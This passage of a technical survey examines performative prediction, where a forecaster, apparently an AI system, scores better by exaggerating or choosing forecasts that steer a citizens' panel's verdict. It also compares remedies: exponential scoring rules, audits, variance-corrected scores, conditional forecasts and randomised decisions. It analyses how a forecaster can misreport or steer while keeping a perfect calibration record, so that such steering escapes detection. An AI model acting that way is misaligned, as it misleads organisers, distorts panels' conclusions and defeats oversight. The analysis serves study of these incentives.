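Other critics accepted the mathematics but doubted that it described society. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) stresses that the 1954 papers showed only that accurate public prediction was possible, and cites Henshel (1995) for the view that people's reactions are rarely continuous enough for the result to apply. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, continued Grunberg and Modigliani's work with a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, and found that even under well-behaved conditions, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. Simon was still defending the possibility in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997), more than four decades after his first paper on the subject.

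For a single yes-or-no verdict, it seems reasonable to start by assuming that the probability of a yes changes continuously with the forecast, unless someone has attached a fixed rule to the forecast. Under that assumption, at least one forecast would be accurate, and there may be more.

### A panel with three accurate forecasts

A panel can have more than one accurate forecast only if its response function has a slope of at least 1 somewhere, meaning that over some range the response moves at least as far as the forecast does. Accurate forecasts are fixed points of that function, and between two fixed points the response must rise by exactly as much as the forecast, so its average slope there is 1.

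Oesterheld and colleagues give an example for the newspaper whose AI forecasts a bank run. Applied to the panel, their response function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so a forecast of any of these is accurate once the panel has read it. Between 0.6 and 0.9, the panel's probability of endorsing is higher than the forecast. For example, it is 0.772 after the panel reads 0.75. Between 0.1 and 0.6, the probability is lower than the forecast, and it is 0.355 after the panel reads 0.4. The slope of the panel's probability as a function of the forecast is 1.225 at 0.6.

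A response this strong is easier to imagine in a bank run than in a deliberation. A depositor who expects others to withdraw has a good reason to withdraw too, because the bank may run out of money. A panel member who expects others to endorse a proposal has no comparable reason to agree, although the forecast might still count as evidence about the proposal or create pressure to conform. The example shows what a forecaster could do with a panel this responsive, but the slope is not an estimate of how real panels behave.

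| Forecast the panel reads | Probability of endorsement | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | −0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | −0.054 |

A forecaster that can report any probability gets its highest expected score by reporting 1. The panel then endorses with probability 0.946, so the forecast is wrong by 0.054. The incentive to shade an accurate forecast also applies here, since 1 exaggerates the accurate forecast of 0.9. The best low report is about 0.03, which exaggerates the accurate forecast of 0.1 in the same way but scores less. Exaggerating upwards gains more certainty per unit of error because the panel is more responsive near 0.9 (slope 0.64) than near 0.1 (slope 0.4).

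Suppose the forecaster can no longer exaggerate and may report only accurate forecasts. It can still choose among three, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. An accurate forecast loses points only because the verdict is unpredictable, so 0.1 and 0.9 each earn −0.09, while 0.6 earns −0.24. This panel would endorse with probability 0.6 if it saw no forecast, so the forecast that leaves that probability unchanged has the lowest score.

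The choice between accurate forecasts affects how many panels endorse far more than the exaggeration did. With a slope of 0.3, the score-maximising forecast led 22 or 23 more panels in a thousand to endorse. Here, an accurate forecast of 0.9 leads 300 more in a thousand to endorse than would without a forecast, and an accurate forecast of 0.1 leads 500 fewer. The forecaster is honest in every case, because each report is a fixed point.

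Under the Brier score, the forecaster doesn't care whether the panel endorses or rejects, as long as the verdict is nearly certain. A trivial difference between panels can therefore determine which verdict the forecaster brings about. An accurate forecast at the lower fixed point, 0.1, has an expected score of −0.09. If the upper fixed point were at 0.91, an accurate forecast there would score −0.0819, and the forecaster would choose it and bring about endorsement. If it were at 0.89, the score would be −0.0979, and the forecaster would choose 0.1 and bring about rejection. A shift of 0.02 in one fixed point would change the panel's probability of endorsing from 0.91 to 0.1, for reasons unrelated to the proposal's merits.

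### No strictly proper rule prefers the middle

One might hope to choose a scoring rule that pays best for 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues prove in an appendix that no strictly proper rule can do this. An accurate report of p earns G(p), and the curve of G bends upwards for every strictly proper rule. The middle fixed point is a weighted average of the outer two, since 0.6 = 0.375 × 0.1 + 0.625 × 0.9. Because the curve bends upwards, its height at 0.6 is less than the same weighted average of its heights at 0.1 and 0.9:

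G(0.6) < 0.375 · G(0.1) + 0.625 · G(0.9)

At least one of the outer fixed points must therefore score higher than the middle one. With the logarithmic score, for example, the middle point, 0.6, scores −0.673 and the outer two score −0.325 each.

For a yes-or-no verdict, the accurate forecast with the highest expected score is always the one that gives "yes" the highest or the lowest probability. With more options, the forecaster never picks an accurate forecast that is a weighted average of other accurate forecasts. For example, suppose a panel is choosing among three sites for a new hospital, and four forecasts of its choice would be accurate. One gives each site an equal chance, and the other three each give a different site a probability of 0.8 and the remaining two 0.1 each. The even forecast is the average of the other three, so under any strictly proper rule at least one of them has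 a higher expected score.

The operator can influence which extreme the forecaster prefers. Suppose it adds a bonus of 0.01 to the Brier score whenever the panel endorses. The rule is still strictly proper, because for any fixed probability of endorsement the expected bonus is the same whatever the forecaster reports. But the accurate forecast of 0.9 now has an expected score of −0.081 and the accurate forecast of 0.1 has one of −0.089, so the forecaster brings about endorsement. The operator may in effect be choosing the panel's conclusion when it chooses between proper rules, even if it thinks the choice is only technical.

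Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that we might want more than accuracy from a very capable forecaster. Ideally it wouldn't consider how to influence the world at all, or else it would choose good fixed points over bad ones. They also suggest using such a forecaster only where there is a single fixed point and that point is desirable. For a citizens' panel, the first condition is more practical, since a slope below 1 guarantees a single fixed point. The second is awkward, because an organiser who already knew which conclusion was desirable would have less need of the panel. Boeken and colleagues propose a different kind of score, which estimates the gap between forecast and result. It would give all three accurate forecasts the same score, but a forecaster with no preference among them would still have to report one.

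### Calibrated forecasts for any response

Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani proved that an accurate forecast exists, but did not explain how a forecaster that doesn't know the response function could find it. Perdomo gives a method that works even if the response function jumps, provided the forecaster is allowed to randomise. Where the function jumps over the diagonal, the forecaster can alternate between a forecast just below the jump and one just above it, so that errors in opposite directions cancel.

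Perdomo's standard of accuracy is a version of calibration. Let x be what the forecaster knows about a case, such as the topic and the make-up of the panel, and let c(x, p) be a test that gives each case a weight. The forecaster passes the test if the average of c(x, p)(y − p) is close to zero. If c is 1 for every case, the test requires only that the average forecast match the average outcome, which is how Perdomo describes the aim of the 1954 papers. If c is 1 for rural panels that read a forecast above 0.8 and 0 for all others, the average forecast must match the average outcome within that group. A forecaster that passes every test in a collection is multicalibrated with respect to that collection.

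The method treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. K29, an algorithm that copes with such an opponent, keeps a record of its errors. For each possible forecast in a new case, it adds up its past errors, y − p, giving more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new one and to earlier forecasts close to the one being considered. A positive total means outcomes in similar situations have exceeded the forecasts. The algorithm reports 1 if the total is still positive at a forecast of 1, and 0 if the total is negative at a forecast of 0. Otherwise it searches for a forecast at which the total is zero. Whatever the opponent then does, the new error can't systematically add to the old ones.

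The search and Simon's argument both apply the intermediate value theorem, but to different curves. Simon had to assume that the public's reaction was continuous, whereas K29 requires continuity only in its own record of errors, which its designers can ensure by how they weight past cases. After n cases, the forecaster keeps the n forecasting rules it has used and picks one at random for each new case. Perdomo proves that its remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as fast as in ordinary forecasting, where nobody reacts to the forecast.

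"Efficient" here means that the number of cases and the computing time grow slowly, but both can still be large for a panel. Even on the weakest test, which only requires forecasts to be right on average, Perdomo's bound requires about 25,000 panels to guarantee an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. The bound covers the worst possible response, so a real forecaster might need far fewer. Still, the result is more relevant to systems that make many forecasts a day than to one that forecasts a few panels a year.

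### Calibrated and uninformative

Perdomo also proves that a forecaster can pass these tests and still be as bad as possible by the usual measure of accuracy. In his example there is no background information, and the response function is

f(p) = p + 0.01 if p ≤ 0.5

f(p) = p − 0.01 if p > 0.5

Suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between reporting 0.5 and 0.502. The panel endorses with probability 0.51 if the forecast is 0.5, and with probability 0.492 if it is 0.502. Every forecast is therefore wrong by exactly 0.01, but the average forecast and the average probability of endorsement are both 0.501. If the two forecasts are brought closer together, the forecaster can come as close as we like to passing every test whose weight changes smoothly with the forecast. Only a test that gives entirely different weights to 0.5 and the number just above it could detect the error.

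This forecaster's expected Brier score is about −0.25, and no single fixed forecast would do worse. The forecaster explains none of the variance, because it reports roughly one half every time and the panel is then about equally likely to endorse or not. A forecaster that reported 0 or 1 would score −0.01 in expectation, because the panel endorses with probability 0.99 after reading 1 and with probability 0.01 after reading 0.

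Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to "*steer* the data" as well as match it. That is sensible advice for a hospital that predicts heart disease in order to prevent it, although the hospital would also have to say which outcome it wants, since the squared error is just as low when everyone falls ill as predicted. For a forecast of reflective endorsement, steering is the harm to be avoided. The panel in the example moves almost exactly to whatever the forecast says, so every forecast from 0 to 1 is accurate to within 0.01. Requiring accuracy therefore hardly restricts the forecaster, which can produce whichever verdict it likes and remain almost perfectly honest.

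### Why a calibration record can't reveal steering

If a forecaster is multicalibrated, the outcomes look like random draws from its forecasts. Perdomo points out that an observer might infer that the forecaster is very good and has no influence on the outcomes.

Suppose a forecaster reports 0.9 to each of a thousand panels with the cubic response function, and about 900 endorse. Its calibration is perfect, but a thousand panels that ignored forecasts and would have endorsed with probability 0.9 anyway would produce the same record. Sorting the results by topic, region or members' age wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because about 90% endorse within every group. Comparing scores wouldn't help either. A rival that reported 0.6 to similar panels would see about 600 endorse and be just as well calibrated, but its average Brier score would be −0.24, compared with −0.09 for the first forecaster.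 An auditor who relied on the Brier score would therefore choose the forecaster that had changed more verdicts.

The record contains no panel that read a different forecast or none at all. If the organisers withheld the forecast from 20 of these panels, about 12 would endorse. If each panel's true probability of endorsing were 0.9, 12 or fewer endorsements would occur less than once in a thousand times, so this small comparison would reveal an influence that a thousand published forecasts could not.

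## Changing the scoring rule so that honesty pays

An operator can't tell from a forecaster's record whether it steered the panels it forecast, so removing the motive in advance would be better. Under an ordinary proper rule, the forecaster misreports because it has a stake in a verdict it can influence. Three proposals change how the operator pays a single forecaster for a single forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues keep a proper scoring rule, with stakes that grow exponentially. Chan replaces the score with a flat fee and a fine for misreporting. Boeken and colleagues score one forecast on several panels and subtract the part of the loss that comes from chance.

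### Exponential stakes

At a best report strictly between 0 and 1, the error equals the panel's slope times g(p)/g′(p), the forecaster's stake divided by the rate at which it grows. The operator can't choose the slope, but it can choose g. Under the Brier score, g(p)/g′(p) is p − ½, which is large for any confident forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues look for a rule that makes this ratio small everywhere. If the stake always grows at K times its own size, the ratio is 1/K at every report. The exponential function grows in this way, so they set g(p) = exp(Kp), which (up to a constant factor) gives the payments

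S(p, 1) = exp(Kp) · (1 − p + 1/K)

S(p, 0) = exp(Kp) · (1/K − p)

The rule is strictly proper for any positive K. If the panel's response is never steeper than L, the forecast is wrong by at most L/K, so an operator who will tolerate an error of ε can set K = L/ε. This is the paper's Theorem 5, which holds for any smooth response as long as the operator knows a limit on its slope. When L is below 1, raising K to L/((1 − L)ε) also brings the report within ε of the fixed point. For a slope of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, that value is 900.

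(The proof that Oesterheld and colleagues give in their supplement sets K at half of L/ε, which is too small by their own bound. The theorem still holds, because K can be as large as the operator likes.)

For the panel with a slope of 0.3 and a fixed point of 0.6, the expected score is exp(Kp) · (1/K − 0.7(p − 0.6)). It is highest at p = 0.6 + 3/(7K), where the error is exactly 0.3/K.

| Rule | Best report | Endorsement | Error | Cost of a misreport at 2/3, relative to 1/2 | Cost at 0.9, relative to 0.1 |
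|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.053 | 1 | 1 |
| K = 10 | 0.643 | 0.613 | 0.030 | 5.3 | 3,000 |
| K = 30 | 0.614 | 0.604 | 0.010 | 148 | 26 billion |
| K = 100 | 0.604 | 0.601 | 0.003 | 17 million | 5.5 × 10³⁴ |

The last two columns show the drawback of the extra accuracy. Under the Brier score, overstating the probability by 0.05 lowers the forecaster's expected score by the same amount at every true probability. Under the exponential rule, the loss is proportional to exp(Kp). If K is 30 and a misreport costs the forecaster one cent when the true probability is 0.1, the same misreport costs about $265 million when it is 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues call such payments unrealistic for a human expert. They also warn that a model trained on the rule might forecast much worse near one half than near two thirds. Its training would respond almost entirely to the few panels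 with the highest probabilities.

Under the exponential rule, the forecaster also scores higher if the panel endorses, whatever forecast it reports. A Brier-scored forecaster instead scores higher if the panel reaches the verdict it called more likely. This difference matters little when the panel has one fixed point and K is large, but it matters a great deal for the panel with accurate forecasts at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. With K = 30, the forecaster's best report for that panel is about 0.94, and the panel then endorses with probability 0.92. If the operator uses the mirror image of the rule, with stakes that grow towards rejection, the best report is about 0.08 and the panel endorses with probability 0.09. Both forecasts are accurate to within about two percentage points, which is all that Theorem 5 guarantees.

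### Why the stakes must be so uneven

A different proper rule could reduce the imbalance. For example, the operator could use the stake sinh(K(p − ½)), where sinh(x) is half of exp(x) − exp(−x). This stake is zero at one half, grows in magnitude towards 0 and 1, and satisfies the same limit of L/K on the error. With K = 30, a small misreport at 0.9 is penalized about 81,000 times as heavily as one at 0.5, which is far less than 26 billion times but still impractical.

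Oesterheld and colleagues prove in Theorem 6 that exponential variation is unavoidable. Their proof uses a panel that reacts against forecasts with slope −L around a fixed point. A report at distance d from the fixed point is then wrong by (1 + L)d. To keep the error within ε, the best report under the rule must therefore lie within δ = ε/(1 + L) of the fixed point.

Suppose the forecaster lowers its report by 2δ from the best one. This raises the panel's probability of endorsing by 2Lδ, which benefits a forecaster with a positive stake. The rule can deter the move only if the stake at the higher report exceeds the stake at the lower one by a proportion of at least 2L/(L + 3). The fixed point could be anywhere on the scale, so the stake must grow at this rate along the whole scale. For a slope of 0.3 and a tolerance of 0.01, it must grow by at least 18% for every 0.03 of probability, and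 these increases compound. Where the stake is negative, the same argument applies with the directions reversed.

The theorem compares the cost of misreporting by 4δ at different true probabilities. Between any two probabilities p₁ and p₂ that aren't too close to 0 or 1, the highest such cost divided by the lowest is at least

L/(2L + 6) · (3(L + 1)/(L + 3))^((L + 1)(p₂ − p₁)/(8ε) − 5/2)

For L = 0.3, ε = 0.001 and the range from ¼ to ¾, this is (1/22) · 1.182^78.75, or about 23,000. It is this large even though the misreport is only 0.003 and the range excludes the extreme probabilities, where one might expect trouble. For a tolerance of 0.01, however, the formula gives 0.12, which is uninformative because a ratio of highest to lowest is always at least 1. The theorem therefore rules out practical stakes for an operator who demands very high accuracy. For moderate accuracy, it doesn't rule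 out a gentler rule than the exponential one, though Oesterheld and colleagues don't provide one.

### When the panel can stay undecided

A real panel may endorse the proposal, reject it or fail to reach a conclusion, so a full forecast gives three probabilities that add up to 1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove in Theorem 7 that, with three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the best report arbitrarily accurate if the operator knows only a limit on the slope of the response.

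The proof is easiest to follow if we picture G, the expected score of an accurate forecast, as the height of a landscape above the triangle. The forecaster wants to move the panel uphill, because accurate forecasts earn more there. With two outcomes, the forecaster's report and the panel can move only along the same line. The exponential rule relies on this restriction, making the stake change very quickly along that line. With three outcomes, the forecaster can instead misreport along a contour, where G is constant.

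Oesterheld and colleagues construct a panel that moves uphill when the report moves sideways. For example, uphill could mean a higher chance of endorsement, and a sideways move could shift probability in the forecast from "reject" to "undecided". Members who read that few people will reject the proposal might become more willing to endorse it, which gives the forecaster a reason to overstate the chance of indecision. The penalty for doing so is very small, because the stake at any point is perpendicular to the contour, so the rule penalizes a sideways error only to the extent that the contour bends.

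The rule can't prevent this by bending every contour sharply. Because G is convex, one of its contours must enclose a circle of fixed size in the middle of the triangle and touch it at some point, and near that point the contour can turn only slowly. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't help either, because it increases the gain from moving the panel and the penalty for the sideways error by the same factor.

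How much accuracy the operator must lose is still an open question. The proof guarantees an error of at least about 0.013L for small slopes L, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and true lists of probabilities. At a slope of 0.3, the proof's steps give a minimum of only about 0.0035, while the Brier score limits the error to about 0.24 for three outcomes. The best possible rule's error lies somewhere between these two figures. Theorem 7 therefore leaves open whether some rule could keep the error to half a percentage point, and Theorem 5 doesn't supply such a rule.

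The operator could avoid the problem by asking only whether the panel will endorse, which combines rejection and indecision into one outcome. Theorem 5 then applies again, but the forecast is less informative. Asking three separate yes-or-no questions and adding up the scores wouldn't work if the forecaster's three answers must add up to 1, because the total is a proper rule for three outcomes, so Theorem 7 applies to it.

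### A flat fee and an audit

Chan notes that experts can be investigated as well as scored. For example, if a financial institution misreports an economic figure, investigators can subpoena its documents. In Chan's model, an audit is more likely to expose a misreport the further the reported probability is from the true one, and an exposed forecaster pays a fine, c. In the strongest version that Chan works out, the probability of exposure is the square of the distance between the reported and true probabilities, so an auditor would catch a forecaster that reported 0.675 instead of 0.6 only about once in 180 attempts.

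Adding the fine to the Brier score reduces the distortion but doesn't eliminate it. For the panel with slope 0.3, Chan's formula gives a best overstatement of

d = 0.06/(0.8 + 2c)

This is 0.075 without a fine, 0.021 if the fine equals the full range of the Brier score, and 0.003 if the fine is ten times that.

Chan's solution is to stop paying for the outcome altogether. The forecaster receives a fixed amount k, whether the panel endorses or rejects, and its expected payment is

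k − c(p̂ − p)²

where p̂ is the report and p is the panel's original probability of endorsing. The forecaster has no stake in the verdict, so it gains nothing by influencing the panel and can only lose by misreporting. Reporting p is strictly best for any positive fine. The same reasoning holds for any audit whose chance of exposing the forecaster is lowest at the true probability and higher everywhere else. Without the audit, a fixed fee isn't a strictly proper scoring rule, since every report would earn k.

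The auditor has to know p, or at least know when a report is far from it. Chan acknowledges that the model assumes this knowledge, and that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as an accurate one. For the financial institution, documents record what the expert believed. A citizens' panel leaves no record of its probability of endorsing, and its single verdict is almost no evidence of whether that probability was 0.6 or 0.675. For the difference between those two numbers to reach two standard errors, an auditor relying on verdicts alone would need about 170 similar panels that had seen no forecast, and their verdicts would make the forecaster largely unnecessary.

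An audit could instead compare the report with what the forecaster believes. For a human expert, notes and emails might reveal this. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent would be a method for reading its beliefs directly. Oesterheld and colleagues mention research on extracting a model's knowledge without depending on its incentive to report honestly. But an operator with a reliable method of this kind could take the forecast straight from the model's beliefs and wouldn't need to reward its report. Chan leaves open how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

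The fee also leaves the forecaster with little reason to become well informed. Better knowledge of the panel earns a better score under a scoring rule, but under Chan's scheme it only reduces the expected fine, so when the fine is small, a lazy forecaster has nearly the same income as a careful one. Chan lists this as a limitation, because a forecaster that doesn't already know the true probability needs an incentive to learn it.

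### Removing the reward for predictability

Under the Brier score, a forecaster steers the panel in order to reduce the variance of the verdict. Boeken and colleagues propose penalizing the forecaster only for the squared error, (p − f(p))². They call this the performative divergence and prove in their Theorem 5 that, under a strictly proper rule, it is zero when the forecast is accurate and positive otherwise.

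The operator can't calculate the divergence directly, because it doesn't know f(p), but it can estimate it by showing the same forecast to several panels. Suppose n panels deliberate independently on the same proposal after reading the forecast p, and a share r of them endorse. The estimate for the Brier score, from Lemma 1 in the paper, is

D = (r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

and the forecaster's score is −D. The term subtracted is an estimate of how much the share r varies by chance.

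To see that D is right on average, write q for f(p), the true probability of endorsement. The share r has mean q and variance q(1 − q)/n, so

average of (r − p)² = (q − p)² + q(1 − q)/n

The average of r(1 − r) is q(1 − q)(n − 1)/n. It is slightly smaller than q(1 − q) because r varies around q. Dividing by n − 1 gives q(1 − q)/n, which is exactly the unwanted term above. Subtracting it leaves

average of D = (q − p)²

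The case of two panels shows why this works. D is then (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p), the error on the first verdict multiplied by the error on the second. If the panels are independent, the effect of chance averages out of the product, but a mistake in the forecast remains because it shifts both errors by the same amount. With more panels, D is the average of this product over all pairs, so the method needs at least two panels.

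For the panel with slope 0.3, a forecaster that overstates by d is wrong by 0.7d, so its expected score is −0.49d². This score doesn't have the 0.06d term that rewarded overstating under the Brier score, so the best report is 0.6. In general the expected score is −(1 − a)²d², so 0.6 is the best report for every slope a below 1, and the operator doesn't need to know a. The forecaster still influences the panel but can no longer raise its score by making the panel predictable.

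Suppose an operator shows the forecast 0.675 to ten such panels and six endorse. The squared gap is (0.6 − 0.675)² = 0.0056 and the correction is 0.24/9 = 0.0267, so the estimate is −0.021. The estimate can be negative even though a squared error can't, and here the forecaster receives a reward of 0.021 for an inaccurate forecast. The true probability of endorsement is 0.6225, which makes the true squared error 0.0028. Other batches of ten panels would give very different estimates.

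| Panels endorsing, out of 10 | Probability | Estimated squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 4% | 0.117 or more |
| 4 | 9% | 0.049 |
| 5 | 18% | 0.003 |
| 6 | 25% | −0.021 |
| 7 | 23% | −0.023 |
| 8 | 14% | −0.002 |
| 9 | 5% | 0.041 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.106 |

The estimate is negative in about 63% of batches, but large positive values in the others bring the average to 0.0028. The estimate's standard deviation is 0.039, about fourteen times the quantity it estimates. According to Corollary 1 in the paper by Boeken and colleagues, a forecaster that maximises its expected score still does best to be accurate despite this noise, even if the operator uses only two panels. But the noise matters to a forecaster that has to learn from its scores, and to a human expert who dislikes risk.

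Boeken and colleagues also tested the estimate on simulated datasets of 2 to 46 observations, using one correct and one incorrect forecast. It was right on average, as the proof implies. A simpler estimate that leaves out the correction was biased, although the bias shrank as the datasets grew. For forecasts of a quantity, such as the share of members in favour, Lemma 1 gives a second unbiased estimate based on the distances between the results of different panels.

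Using several panels reduces the distortion even without the correction. If the operator uses the penalty (r − p)² with ten panels, the variance has a tenth of its usual weight, and the best report at slope 0.3 falls from 0.675 to about 0.606. The correction removes the remaining distortion if the panels are independent.

### What the operator still has to supply

The score requires at least two panels on the same proposal, but many deliberations happen only once. South Korea, for example, convened a single panel on whether to resume building two reactors. An organiser could recruit more people and divide them into separate panels, but this would add to the expense that made a forecast attractive.

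Independence is also hard to arrange. Panels may hear the same expert witness, follow the same news or talk to one another. If the correlation between two panels' verdicts is ρ, the average of D becomes (q − p)² + ρq(1 − q), and the reward for predictability returns with weight ρ. A correlation of 0.1 has the same effect as using ten panels without the correction, so the best report is again about 0.606, which is still a large improvement on 0.675.

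If an operator has only one panel per proposal, pooling different proposals that received the same forecast can make the incentives worse. Suppose one panel will endorse with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.9, and neither responds to forecasts. Accurate forecasts average a score of zero when each proposal has two panels. A forecaster that reports 0.6 for both proposals is wrong by 0.3 in opposite directions, so the average product of its errors is −0.09 and its average score is +0.09. It therefore scores better by hiding the difference between the panels. To avoid this, the panels in a batch must have the same probability of endorsing, as Corollary 1 assumes.

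Boeken and colleagues define a good score by what it rewards when the forecaster knows how the panel will respond. A forecaster that is uncertain about the response may again prefer predictable panels. Suppose it thinks a report of 0.6 would make the probability of endorsement either 0.5 or 0.7, and a report of 0.9 would make it either 0.88 or 0.92, with both values equally likely in each case. Each report matches the average probability it would lead to. But the expected squared difference between report and probability is 0.01 for the first and 0.0004 for the second, so the forecaster prefers to report 0.9. The Brier score also favours 0.9 here, but because the verdict would be closer to certain. It depends only on the average probability and doesn't separately penalise uncertainty about the panel's response. Subtracting the variance of the verdict removes the error due to chance, but not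 the error due to the forecaster's ignorance.

When the forecaster does know the response, the score gives it no reason to prefer one accurate forecast to another. With the panel whose fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the forecaster therefore no longer has a motive to push the verdict towards near-certainty, but it has none to choose 0.6 either. Its choice has to depend on something else, such as its starting guess or the order in which it considers reports.

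If the panel follows forecasts closely, a weak outside motive could also decide the verdict. At a slope of 0.9, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.6 loses the forecaster only 0.0009 points on average but raises the probability of endorsement by 0.27. A bonus of 0.01 points for endorsement would then add 0.0027 points on average, three times the loss from inaccuracy.

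## Conditional forecasts and competing forecasters

In the repairs so far, the forecaster gives one number, which the panel then reads. An organiser could instead ask for a list of how likely the panel is to endorse the proposal if it reads a forecast of 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, or no forecast. The organiser keeps the list private, picks one of these texts and shows the panel only that. Such a list is a conditional forecast, a set of forecasts with one for each action someone might take or text someone might show. Predictions of global temperature under different pollution scenarios have the same form.

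For the panel with slope 0.3, the correct answers for the three numbers are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.63. They stay correct whatever the forecaster writes, because the panel never sees the list. An honest list with enough texts gives the response function, from which the organiser could read off that 0.6 is the accurate number to publish. For the panel with accurate forecasts at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the organiser could see all three and choose among them, instead of leaving the choice to a forecaster that avoids the middle one. The difficulty is getting the forecaster to fill in the list honestly.

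### When the forecast stops affecting its target

Boeken and colleagues call the target of a conditional forecast forecast-invariant if the probability of each outcome, given the action, is the same for every forecast. Their Theorem 1 says when a causal diagram guarantees this. Draw an arrow from each cause to its effect. If the forecast affects the choice of text, the text affects the verdict, and no other route leads from forecast to verdict, then a correct conditional forecast always exists. If there is another route, the diagram allows some panel for which no list is correct. Members might get hold of the list, for example, and reject the proposal if "certain to endorse" appears anywhere on it, but endorse it otherwise. (A particular panel can still have a correct forecast despite such a route. In the running example the panel reads the forecast directly, and 0.6 is accurate.)

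Conditional forecasts solve the problem in the Covid-19 example, where social distancing made every unconditional forecast wrong. The pair "many infections without distancing, few with it" remains correct when officials act on it.

The condition is easy to break with a citizens' panel. A journalist who publishes the list gives the forecasts another way to affect the outcome, and so does an organiser who introduces the proposal more warmly after reading an encouraging answer. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes a professor who asks for predictions about several restaurants without saying what he would order at each. A prediction that he won't enjoy his lunch might still affect the meal by leading him to order something cheap. The list therefore has to describe each option in enough detail that the forecasts can affect only which option is chosen.

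The condition also fails when a hidden factor affects both the choice and the verdict. Suppose the organiser chooses between two drafts of a proposal, partly by the forecasts and partly by a private sense of the panel's mood. If the organiser picks the first draft despite a poor forecast, the mood was probably good. So when the first draft is picked, the panel endorses it more often after poor forecasts than after good ones, even though nobody on the panel has seen a forecast.

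### A lie that nobody tests

Even if the organiser satisfies this condition, an ordinary scoring rule can reward a false list of forecasts. Othman and Sandholm showed this in "Decision Rules and Decision Markets" (2010) with an example that applies directly to a panel. An organiser has two drafts, and the panel would endorse the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. The organiser asks for a forecast of each, puts the draft with the higher forecast to the panel, and pays the Brier score on that draft only.

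An honest forecaster reports 0.5 for the first draft and 0.25 for the second. The panel gets the first draft, and the expected score is −0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for the first draft, the panel gets the second, and the expected score rises to about −0.19. This lie halves the chance of endorsement. The forecaster's calibration record stays perfect, because the report on the second draft was honest and nobody will learn how the panel would have voted on the first.

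The forecaster has this motive whenever the more popular draft is also the harder one to predict. Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove it. Under the logarithmic score, the same lie raises the expected score from −0.69 to −0.56. Othman and Sandholm proved that with one forecaster and an organiser who always chooses the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats the possible outcomes alike can guarantee both that the best option wins and that its forecast is honest.

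### Lying about the published number

The same problem affects the choice of number to publish. Suppose the organiser publishes whichever of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 is accurate according to the forecaster's list, and the panel has a slope of 0.3.

| Number the panel reads | Endorsement | Expected Brier score for an honest answer | Expected Brier score for calling the number accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | −0.2451 | −0.2500 |
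| 0.6 | 0.60 | −0.2400 | −0.2400 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | −0.2331 | −0.2380 |

If the forecaster's list is honest, the organiser publishes 0.6 and the forecaster scores −0.24. The forecaster can get 0.7 published, and score slightly higher at −0.238, by writing 0.7 beside 0.7 and any number other than 0.6 beside 0.6. If the organiser would publish any number the forecaster called accurate, the forecaster's best choice would be 0.675, the same as without a list.

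This lie is worse than the one about the drafts because the forecast for the chosen text is itself false. Boeken and colleagues show in their Theorem 2 that ordinary scoring rules generally allow such lies. The theorem applies when one of two options is easier to predict and a false forecast of it still scores better than an honest forecast of the harder one. Here the harder option is showing 0.6 and the easier one is showing 0.7. An honest forecast of the harder option scores −0.24, the false forecast of the easier one scores −0.238, and an honest forecast of the easier one would score −0.2331. The proof supposes a decision-maker who takes the easier option only after hearing that false forecast. An organiser who insists on publishing an "accurate" number behaves this way.

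Theorem 2 also covers decision-makers who choose partly at random. Suppose the organiser tosses a coin, publishes the number listed as accurate on heads, and publishes one of the three numbers at random on tails. Lying gains the forecaster 0.0020 points half the time, or 0.0010 on average. It loses the forecaster 0.0049 points when the random draw is 0.7, which happens one time in six, so the average loss is about 0.0008 and the forecaster still does better by lying.

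### Random choice with weighted scores

Random choice makes honest forecasting the best strategy if the organiser also changes the payment. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues proposed dividing the score by the probability with which the decision-maker took the action. Suppose the organiser puts the draft with the higher forecast to the panel with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. A score on the draft with the lower forecast is multiplied by ten, which offsets its one-in-ten chance of being chosen. The forecaster's expected payment is then the sum of its expected scores on both drafts, whichever has the higher forecast. Honest forecasts of 0.5 and 0.25 have an expected total of −0.4375, and forecasting 0.2 for the first draft instead lowers that total to −0.5275.

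Chen and colleagues also prove that a forecaster can be strictly better off telling the truth about every option only if every option has some chance of being taken. Two forecasters who disagree only about an option that the organiser never takes would receive the same expected payment for any given report, so no payment could make each of them strictly prefer to report its own belief. The stakes grow without limit as the organiser takes bad options less often. If the organiser uses a draft only one time in a hundred, the Brier score for that draft is multiplied by 100, and a forecaster that honestly gave a probability of 0.25 that the panel would endorse it loses about 56 points if the panel does.

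The organiser must also keep the promise to choose at random. Chen and colleagues discuss a manager who asks experts which of two developers would finish a project on time and must then sometimes hire the slower one, which they call "simply not credible behavior". An organiser testing published numbers must also show a panel 0.7 to check how it responds, even though that number is false according to an honest list. Warning members that some numbers are random might make them trust every number less, which would change the response function under study.

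*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), which surveys these remedies, instead scores advice against an outcome that the advice can't affect, even if people follow it. An organiser could do something similar by convening a second panel that never sees a forecast and scoring the forecaster only on that panel's verdict. An ordinary proper rule would then reward honesty again. But the forecast would describe a panel that sees no forecast, so it might be inaccurate once published.

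### Paying for the result

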